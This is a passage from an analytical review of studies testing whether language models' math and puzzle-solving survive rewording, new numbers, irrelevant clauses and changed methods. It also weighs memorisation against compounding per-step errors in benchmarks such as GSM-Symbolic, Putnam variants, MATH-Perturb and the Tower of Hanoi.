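Rewording can also introduce errors into the questions. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest recent losses. Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 84.9 per cent on the original questions, lost 8.8 points with synonyms. But the language model that chose the synonyms also reworded the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of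 needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too.

Synonyms lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 9.3 points in that test but by only 0.83 in *Brittlebench*, where GPT-4o reworded the questions. The benchmarks differ, but the rewritten technical terms probably explain much of the gap, though they can't explain everything. Kostić and colleagues also used SQuAD, in which a model has to find the answer in a passage, and left the answer's wording intact. Most models' exact-match scores still fell by 3 to 6 points. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for a similar meaning, no model lost more than 2.6 points.

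The small losses may also understate what happens when a person phrases a problem awkwardly or unexpectedly, because language models wrote the new versions in all the recent studies of rewording described here. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's rewordings raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B by about 2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model which rewords a question may put it into more standard language, or that models may find text written by other models easier. They cite an earlier study in which models consistently did worse when people wrote new versions of the instructions.

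### Why rankings change when averages hardly move

In *Brittlebench*, replacing words with synonyms raised the average score of the six open-weight models by 0.4 points. But Llama-3.3-70B fell from 66.4 to 65.6 per cent, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from 64.7 to 66.6 and overtook it. These small changes reversed their order because the two models were originally only 1.7 points apart.

A single change to the text altered the order of the six models in 63 per cent of cases. That figure counts any alteration, however slight. Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, and is 1 when they are identical. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89. For the three kinds of rewording, the average correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89, roughly what a couple of swaps would produce. Quotation marks or blank lines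 around the prompt lowered it to between 0.63 and 0.67. These changes affected some models much more than others. Quotation marks lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 21.6 points but that of Qwen-32B by only 4.6.

The marking method also affects how models rank. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues ranked four open-weight models under different templates. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 with the usual marking and 0.92 when a language model judged the replies. Ran and colleagues ran the models' programs and counted a problem as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. They found correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 across the original, reworded and renumbered problems.

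Changes within one model can also cancel out. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems, and a new wording makes it fail five of those but solve five others, its score is still 90 per cent, although ten results have changed. Someone who wants to solve a particular problem can therefore benefit from trying several wordings, even when rewording doesn't change the model's average score.

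## What happens when names, numbers or irrelevant details change

Neutral rewording now reduces strong models' accuracy only slightly on problems that need a calculation. New numbers and irrelevant clauses have reduced models' accuracy more, and people who think models match patterns rely heavily on these results. The best known come from school math problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues altered in 2024. They wanted scores on many fresh versions of the same problems to reduce the effect of contamination.

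### A hundred school problems in fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from GSM8K and turned each into a template. A template for the problem about Nadia's rolls would have blanks for the name and the three numbers, a list of allowed values for each blank, and conditions such as "she can't sell more rolls than she baked." A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. The researchers read ten versions of each template and later rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

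Of the 25 models, 21 were open-weight models with at most 27 billion weights. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. The results led to three claims. The same model's score varied from one set to the next, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, mainly because of the new numbers. Every model did much worse when an irrelevant clause was added.

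When only the names changed, average accuracy stayed close to the original score, but accuracy still varied between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this variation "striking and concerning" because they would not expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. They did not measure how much pupils' scores vary.

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that some variation in scores is inevitable. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so scores of 76 on one set and 84 on another would be unremarkable. Phi-3-mini averaged 80.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is less than the formula predicts. The formula treats all problems as equally hard, but a real model solves some almost every time and others almost never.

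In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner doesn't resemble a weighted coin. Someone who can solve a problem should also solve it with different names, so the probability of getting the renamed version right, given a right answer to the original, should be 1. For Gemma2-9B it was lower. They concede that even people make slips, but believe these are rare on such easy problems. Their reply is fair about renaming, and it shows that small models were unreliable, but not that memorising the originals was the cause.

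### Why 5,000 answers are worth far fewer

Each model answered 5,000 altered problems, but the results are not independent. A model that can't convert a dozen to twelve will fail nearly every version of a problem about dozens, so the failures after the first few add almost no information.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80 per cent. If all 5,000 answers were independent, the standard error of its score would be about 0.6 points. If the 50 versions of each template always came out the same way, the test would in effect have only 100 independent answers, and the standard error would be 4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. The score on the originals is more uncertain in any case, because there are only 100 of them.

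Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical method that allows for this, a mixed-effects model:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*ₜ

*P* is the probability of a right answer, "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, and *u*ₜ describes how easy template *t* is for the model. The main quantity is *b*, the effect of altering a problem after adjusting for the difficulty of its template. The 100 templates were redrawn at random 2,000 times, with all versions of a template kept together, to measure how much *b* depended on the choice of templates.

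Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only Phi-2's change remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent. The earlier analysis in ICLR Blogposts, for which only each model's overall scores were available, found significant losses in three of 25 models and a significant gain in one. One of the three losses, Gemma-7B's, may reflect a mistake in the original table, which gives two versions of that model the same score of 25.6 per cent on the altered problems. Długosz and colleagues measured Gemma-7B's accuracy at 48.0 per cent on the original problems and 47.7 per cent on the altered ones.

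In the new results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the altered problems, with an average loss of 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a loss of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the lack of a significant drop in the other models doesn't show that they lost nothing. However, all the models attempted the same problems, so anything that made the altered versions harder would have lowered all their scores.

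The larger numbers are one such cause. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. The altered versions have between 100 and 500 toys and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so the template could never produce the original problem. The essay in ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three additions in such a problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1 per cent of the time with the larger numbers. That gap of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's total loss of 5.9 points on the benchmark, although it comes from a single template. For Llama-3-8B the gap was only 0.8 points.

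Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions. The model got 98.9 per cent of them right on the original problems and 98.3 per cent on the altered ones. On a problem with four calculations, this would lower the chance of getting every calculation right from 95.7 to 93.4 per cent. That is a drop of about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9.

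Arithmetic errors seem to explain most of the loss in some models and little of it in others. Długosz and colleagues also asked models to write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran. With this method, Phi-2 scored 63.0 per cent on the originals and 66.6 per cent on the altered problems, so its 20-point loss disappeared. It could set up the calculation with new numbers but could not carry it out. Larger numbers did not explain the loss in Gemma-2-9B or in Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models were repeating patterns from their training. All the models in the re-examination have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

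### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger losses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
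|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Random variation can't explain these losses. The essay in ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the clauses, and it treats this as the study's most interesting result.

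Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models by putting eight solved versions of the same problem into the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, so that a model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. This made little difference to several models, although some weaker ones improved a good deal. Eight solved examples of other problems with irrelevant clauses didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, much as a pupil might multiply whenever a problem mentions a discount.

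It isn't always clear that the added clauses are irrelevant, as two published examples show. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the problem asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The right answer is $291. o1-preview worked out last year's total, $261.90, which is plainly a mistake. In the other, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, but a person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation.

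In March 2026, independent testers tried this on GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their clauses, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which gave 945 usable problems. Accuracy on these fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause says that a later review counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total. On the 117 accepted problems, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

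GPT-4o had lost more than 30 points in the original study, so the choice of clauses seems to matter a lot. The new result also has weaknesses. Claude Opus accepted 36 per cent of the clauses as judge, while the other judge accepted 12 per cent. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, although the losses vanished with either judge's selection. With 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, so the test could miss a small loss.

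Using a language model to judge which details are ambiguous could also be circular. If language models share a tendency to treat harmless details as important, the judge will label those details ambiguous and remove the problems that would have exposed the tendency. People would have to judge the clauses to rule this out. Until they do, the 2024 result is poor evidence that models can't tell what matters in a problem, because an unknown part of the lost accuracy comes from reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant.

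### University problems with new names and numbers

School problems are now so easy for leading models that scores on them can differ only slightly. Hao and colleagues altered much harder problems, taken from the Putnam competitions of 1938 to 2024. The table gives results for six of their 18 models. The figure for renaming is each model's lowest score across the four kinds of new name.

| Model | Original | Worst renaming | Renumbering | Share of original score lost to renumbering |
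|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 38.3% | 29.1% | 30% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 19% |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 14.9 points, the second-largest drop among the 18 models, but its original score was far higher than most. As a share of the original score, the losses in the table are smaller for stronger models. This pattern would appear if understanding grew by degrees, but also if stronger models had simply seen more problems of each type.

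Renaming variables lowers accuracy slightly but consistently. Across 18 models and four kinds of name, accuracy fell in 67 of 72 comparisons. Long names that described the variable correctly made little difference, and o3 gained 1.3 points with them. Misleading mathematical terms and random strings of characters lowered accuracy the most. On a separate set of 514 simpler algebra problems, random strings turned 35 right answers into wrong ones and 13 wrong answers into right ones.

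Hao and colleagues noticed that many models recovered when the prompt told them to change the strange names back to normal ones first, though they had not tested this systematically. The ordinary names may have helped the models recognise a published problem, which would suggest memorisation, but they also make a long formula easier to read and copy, for people as well as models.

Changing the numbers hurt performance much more, and there are three obvious explanations, one of which is contamination. Books have printed the problems and their solutions for decades, and a remembered solution helps a model less when the numbers change. About three quarters of the problems ask for a proof, so remembering the final answer would seldom be enough, but remembering the argument would help.

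New numbers may also make a problem harder, because people who set competitions often choose numbers that keep the calculations simple, and random replacements may not. But if harder calculations were the main cause, one would expect more of the errors to be arithmetical. According to the graders' comments, the mix of errors was nearly the same in every version, and about three fifths of the wrong answers were due to faulty logic.

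The remaining explanation is that some of the renumbered problems are flawed. OpenAI's o3 chose which numbers to change, wrote the new problems and solutions, and checked them. A new version passed only if five separate runs of o3 all accepted it twice in a row. Hao and colleagues calculate the chance that a flawed version would get through:

14 × 0.04¹⁰ < 10⁻¹⁰

Here 0.04 is the chance that a single run wrongly accepts a flawed version, 10 is the number of verdicts needed, and 14 is the number of positions where two successful rounds in a row can occur. The calculation assumes that the ten verdicts are independent, but runs of the same model are likely to overlook the same mistakes. The 0.04 is also doubtful because it comes from one wrong decision among 25 versions that o3 had rejected, and we can't use a sample of rejected versions to estimate how often o3 accepts a flawed one.

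People checked a tenth of the accepted versions and found no serious errors, so flaws in them probably explain at most part of the loss. o3 also wrote reference solutions and used them to help grade the answers, so a mistake in one could lead it to fail a correct proof. Each model attempted each problem only once, and the study gives o3's loss as 12.9 points in one place and 10.3 in another. The results on renaming are easier to interpret, because new names can make a valid problem invalid only if two variables end up with the same name, and a program checked for that.

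In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 Putnam problems and used programs to make versions of 100 of them with new variables and constants. The strongest model they tested, o1-preview, scored 41.9 per cent on the originals and lost 19.6 points on the new versions, almost half of its score. The other 18 models also did worse, and for ten of them the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two scores did not overlap. Because two separately built collections agree, o3's mistakes are unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Gulati and colleagues regard the new versions as equally difficult and take the gap as a sign of memorisation.

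### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A short puzzle with small numbers avoids many of these doubts. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters; how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers, none above 7. They posed each version at least 30 times to separate the effect of the numbers from luck.

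GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Across the four versions, GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4o 59 per cent. Most other models scored below 40 per cent, and several never gave a right answer.

The researchers then changed only the question at the end, to find out which part of the task caused the failures. The models could tell how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in the family. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle and needs the same addition. So neither hard arithmetic nor ignorance of what a sister is can explain the failures. The models could do each part but did not reliably combine them, and their success depended on numbers that should not have mattered.

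These puzzle results are stronger evidence of fragility than the altered school problems, which Nezhurina and colleagues say GPT-4o handled well. But the results all come from one family of puzzles, so they are weaker evidence that models in general are fragile. The researchers call this lack of variety the main limitation of their approach.

Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, about a month after they had published the puzzle. It solved all four versions almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on a closely related puzzle, not yet published, that involved both Alice and Bob. This alone would be weak evidence of memorisation, because one month leaves little time for a puzzle to get into a model's training data. The researchers therefore reproduced the pattern on purpose by training Llama 3.1 8B, which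 had scored close to zero, on examples of the original puzzle. The model then solved most versions of that puzzle nearly every time but still failed on the related one.

Training on one template thus made the model robust to new numbers within that template but taught it very little else. A developer could similarly get a good result on a test like that of Mirzadeh and colleagues by training a model on thousands of renumbered problems.

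Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers in the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent on a version about friends instead of siblings, and did much better with some numbers than with others. A smaller model, trained on DeepSeek's solutions, solved 73 per cent of the AIME 2024 competition problems but only 0.3 per cent of the puzzles about friends. The accuracy of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, and both averaged over 70 per cent across three of the newer puzzles. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these two were trained on similar puzzles, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

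### Problems that no model has seen

Using unpublished problems is the most direct way to deal with contamination. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on 180 olympiad-level maths problems, half of them previously unpublished. For each problem, mathematicians wrote a template and a short program that calculates the answer for any permitted numbers. The organisers report that altered versions made from these templates can systematically mislead recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro.

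Leading models still fail on some altered problems prepared by experts. Their failure rate is harder to judge because the organisers set out to generate adversarial versions, which may not resemble random changes of numbers. Models have also improved quickly since GPT 5.2.

Even expert templates can contain mistakes. One that the organisers published asks for a certain length in a triangle *ABC*, written as a fraction in lowest terms, and takes the sum of the numerator and denominator as the answer. The template allows *BC* = 100, *CA* = 120 and *AB* = 30, which makes the length 12,500/1,781 and the correct answer 14,281. But the template's program tries only denominators below 1,000, so it can't find this fraction. Unless the organisers filter out such cases, they would mark a correct answer wrong.

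Accuracy scores can't show whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it. Entrants in the competition must predict this from the model's internal activity. The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights. A classifier trained on the model's internal state was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so only the second method is clearly better than guessing. If such predictions become accurate, researchers could identify fragile successes without writing new versions of every problem.

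### How much of the loss could be memorisation

Suppose that all the renumbered Putnam problems are valid and as hard as the originals, and that models lost points only where they had memorised a solution and could not adapt it. By a rough calculation, memorised solutions would then account for 19 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's successes, 25 per cent of o3's and 47 per cent of o1-preview's on the problems that Gulati and colleagues collected. If some of the new problems are harder or flawed, the true shares are lower. They could also be somewhat higher, since a model may fail one renumbered problem after memorising the original's solution and, by luck, solve another after getting the original wrong.

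Even on these assumptions, when the numbers change, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still solve most of the problems they originally solved. Stored answers can't explain this, so the claim that such models only repeat solutions word for word is false. Memorised solutions probably do raise their scores on published problems, however.

The pattern of losses also suggests that the models don't look problems up by their exact text. If they did, new names should hurt them almost as much as new numbers, but new numbers lowered the scores of 17 of Hao and colleagues' 18 models more than any kind of new name did. On the school problems, where contamination is most likely, GPT-4o's score barely fell when both names and numbers changed. GPT-4 failed some versions of Alice's puzzle and solved others before anyone is known to have trained it on the puzzle, so its failures can't come from memorising one version.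 They look more like the result of a partly learned procedure, which could be cited as support for either pattern matching or gradual understanding.

Renumbering is also a limited test of memorisation. A model that has memorised the method in a published solution can apply it to new numbers, as Llama learned to do with Alice's sisters. The method still gives the right answer, so the model will score well whether or not it understands why the method works.

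## What happens when a problem needs a different method

When Nadia sells her rolls only in bags of 5, a memorised method no longer helps. This kind of change tests whether a model can identify when a method applies, as well as carry it out.

Testing models on problems that need a different method is also closer to testing what discovery requires. Some open problems have had little attention and can be solved with a standard method, but many are open because the standard methods fail. To solve one of those, a researcher has to notice the failure and look for another method, and rewording or renaming a problem doesn't test that ability.

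### Small edits that make the old method wrong

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. One version usually has new numbers but can still be solved by the original method. The other changes as little of the text as possible while making the original solution fail.

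In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these are runs of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This requires the three to sit in a row with the second speaker in the middle, which happens a third as often, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

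| Model | Original problems | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse when the method had to change. The drop alone is weak evidence that they missed the changes, because the students also deliberately made these versions harder. Even a solver who noticed every change would probably score lower on them.

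The wrong solutions are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. In these cases the models usually ignored the changed condition or applied a familiar technique without checking that it still fitted. They seldom recited an old solution. One problem asked for the smallest integer with a certain property, and o1-mini sometimes gave two integers, 10 and 13, apparently because the original problem had asked for all of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share for o1-mini could easily be 20 or 60 per cent.

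Even if blind reuse of the old method caused 40 per cent of all o1-mini's errors, it made the model fail only about 9 per cent of the altered problems. The model solved 78 per cent of them, which it could not have done by repeating the original solutions. So blind reuse was a weakness of the best models of early 2025, but not their usual way of working.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This helped nearly every model when the method stayed the same. When the method had to change, the larger models corrected between 24 and 40 per cent of their errors but made many new ones by following the example too closely. Most models gained less than five points overall.

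Models may also start calculating too soon. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that models' written reasoning most often went straight to building a solution, while successful attempts tended to begin by picking out the relevant features of the problem. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because those features are easier to pick out in easier problems.

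*MATH-Perturb* did not let models run code, because a brute-force search makes many of the problems trivial. For the round table, a program can list all 720 ordered choices of three speakers and count the 20 that qualify. People who think discovery comes from trying and checking can fairly object that the test leaves out the checking. A model that doesn't notice its method is wrong may still find out when a program contradicts its answer.

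### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a solver may have to do when a problem changes, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. The first is to apply a known method to a harder case, such as counting the rectangles in a figure with twelve corners after practising on one with eight.

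The second is to combine two skills learned separately. A model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. It must then find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factorise into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

The third is to find a new strategy. A model practises counting the five-letter words made from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which it can do case by case. It must then count the *n*-letter words made from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases grows with *n*, but there is a shorter method. Three letters can form 3ⁿ *n*-letter words, and the only impossible ones are the three that repeat a single letter *n* times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

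Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. On harder cases, its accuracy rose by 53 percentage points for logic puzzles but by only 8 for geometry. After training on the four lowest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, the model solved only 3 per cent of those on the fifth level, the same share as before.

The model did worse when it had to combine skills. It often scored above 69 per cent on each skill alone but usually improved little on problems that needed both. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one group of these problems, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some variants. On another group, about the rank of matrices, training lowered accuracy by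 30 points, from 70 per cent to 40.

This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces. If case-by-case counting solves every practice problem, nothing in the training favours a different approach. *OMEGA* is good evidence that narrow practice doesn't lead to new strategies, but weak evidence about leading models, because they train on far more varied problems and Sun and colleagues tested them only on harder cases of known kinds.

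In those tests, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini scored close to full marks on the smallest problems and fell towards zero as the problems grew. More attempts helped with problems of moderate size, but no model solved the largest problems about distributing letters in 32 attempts. In its wrong answers on matrices, DeepSeek-R1 made some arithmetic slips, but it also calculated less and guessed at the answer more as the matrices grew. Calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the text to under 40, though most of the calculations it did make were correct.

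### The argument over "collapse"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) described a similar fall as a collapse, and newspapers reported it as a warning about AI reasoning. The researchers, several of whom had also altered the GSM8K problems, used puzzles they could enlarge step by step.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored zero as more disks were added.

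In the river crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Three pairs with a two-person boat need only 11 crossings. They and the boat have just 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those break the rule. But Claude failed this version, and in river cross
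ing puzzles it typically went wrong after about four moves.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made two main objections. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which makes them unsolvable, but models still lost marks for not solving them. The longest Hanoi solutions also exceeded the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too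 long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They noted that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten, long before the models reached the output limit. Lawsen concedes that the models failed before they ran out of room and suggests that they cut their answers short. That can explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning. The program is also weak evidence, because the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi probably appears many times in the training data.

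Later experiments gave different results for the two puzzles. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On river crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the small crossings with a boat for two, where Claude had failed. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves few safe ways across. The river crossing results therefore don't support the claim that performance generally collapses as puzzles get larger.

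Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on a version of the Tower of Hanoi that required no planning. They gave the models a rule that specifies which disk to move at every step, and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew. Since the models had been given the method, the fall came from errors in carrying out the steps.

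### How small errors produce a steep fall

Dziri and colleagues' formula for independent, uncorrected errors applies here too. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes *t* moves correctly with probability *p*ᵗ, and each extra disk roughly doubles *t*.

| Disks | Moves | Complete solutions if 1 move in 100 is wrong | If 1 move in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
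| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the third column, the score falls from 73 per cent to almost nothing over four extra disks. On a graph, this would look like a collapse in the model's reasoning, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth would only postpone the fall by about three disks.

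Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with a chance of success *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9 per cent it has an even chance of completing 693. In a test of this endurance, models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. With accuracy of at least 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. On the same assumption, GPT-5 made an error about once in 10,000 steps and Gemini about once in 540.

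Real errors are less regular than this. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones, while the reasoning models they tested for this did not. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both.

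Raju and Netrapalli also report that a constant error rate fits their data poorly. They assume that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text add up, and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* measures the noise. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63 per cent at 100 steps would give 80 per cent at 50 and 40 per cent at 200. With accumulating noise, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops more sharply, which looks even more like a collapse. The full formula fitted the data well on most of the eight tasks, but that doesn't prove the mechanism is right. The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because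 the model switched methods as the numbers grew.

If small errors cause the fall, correcting them should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move in a separate request and repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Fairly small models without reasoning were good enough for this method. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a wrong move wins by four votes about once in 100 million moves. The whole solution then succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

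Voting fails when a model is consistently wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half of the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Letting the models work out several moves ahead corrected many of these errors, and GPT-5.2 then solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side. The models got stuck on different moves, which suggests that these moves are not too hard for language models in general.

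Two papers found both gradual and sudden declines. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how the running time of chained pieces of code grows with the input. As the chain grew from one piece to ten, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell gradually from 68.8 to 35.0 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B's score dropped from 53.8 to 3.8 per cent when a second piece was added, almost always because the model ran out of its allowance before answering. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor per step in two of its three kinds of task. In the third, models scored close to zero beyond five steps, and changing the prompt did not help.

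The steep fall on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore weak evidence about discovery, because the same method works at every size. The fall does matter for long proofs, where one uncorrected slip can ruin the result, but a checker can catch such slips. The failures in *MATH-Perturb* and *OMEGA* are more relevant to discovery, because the models had to change methods.

### Unfamiliar puzzles from 2024 to 2026

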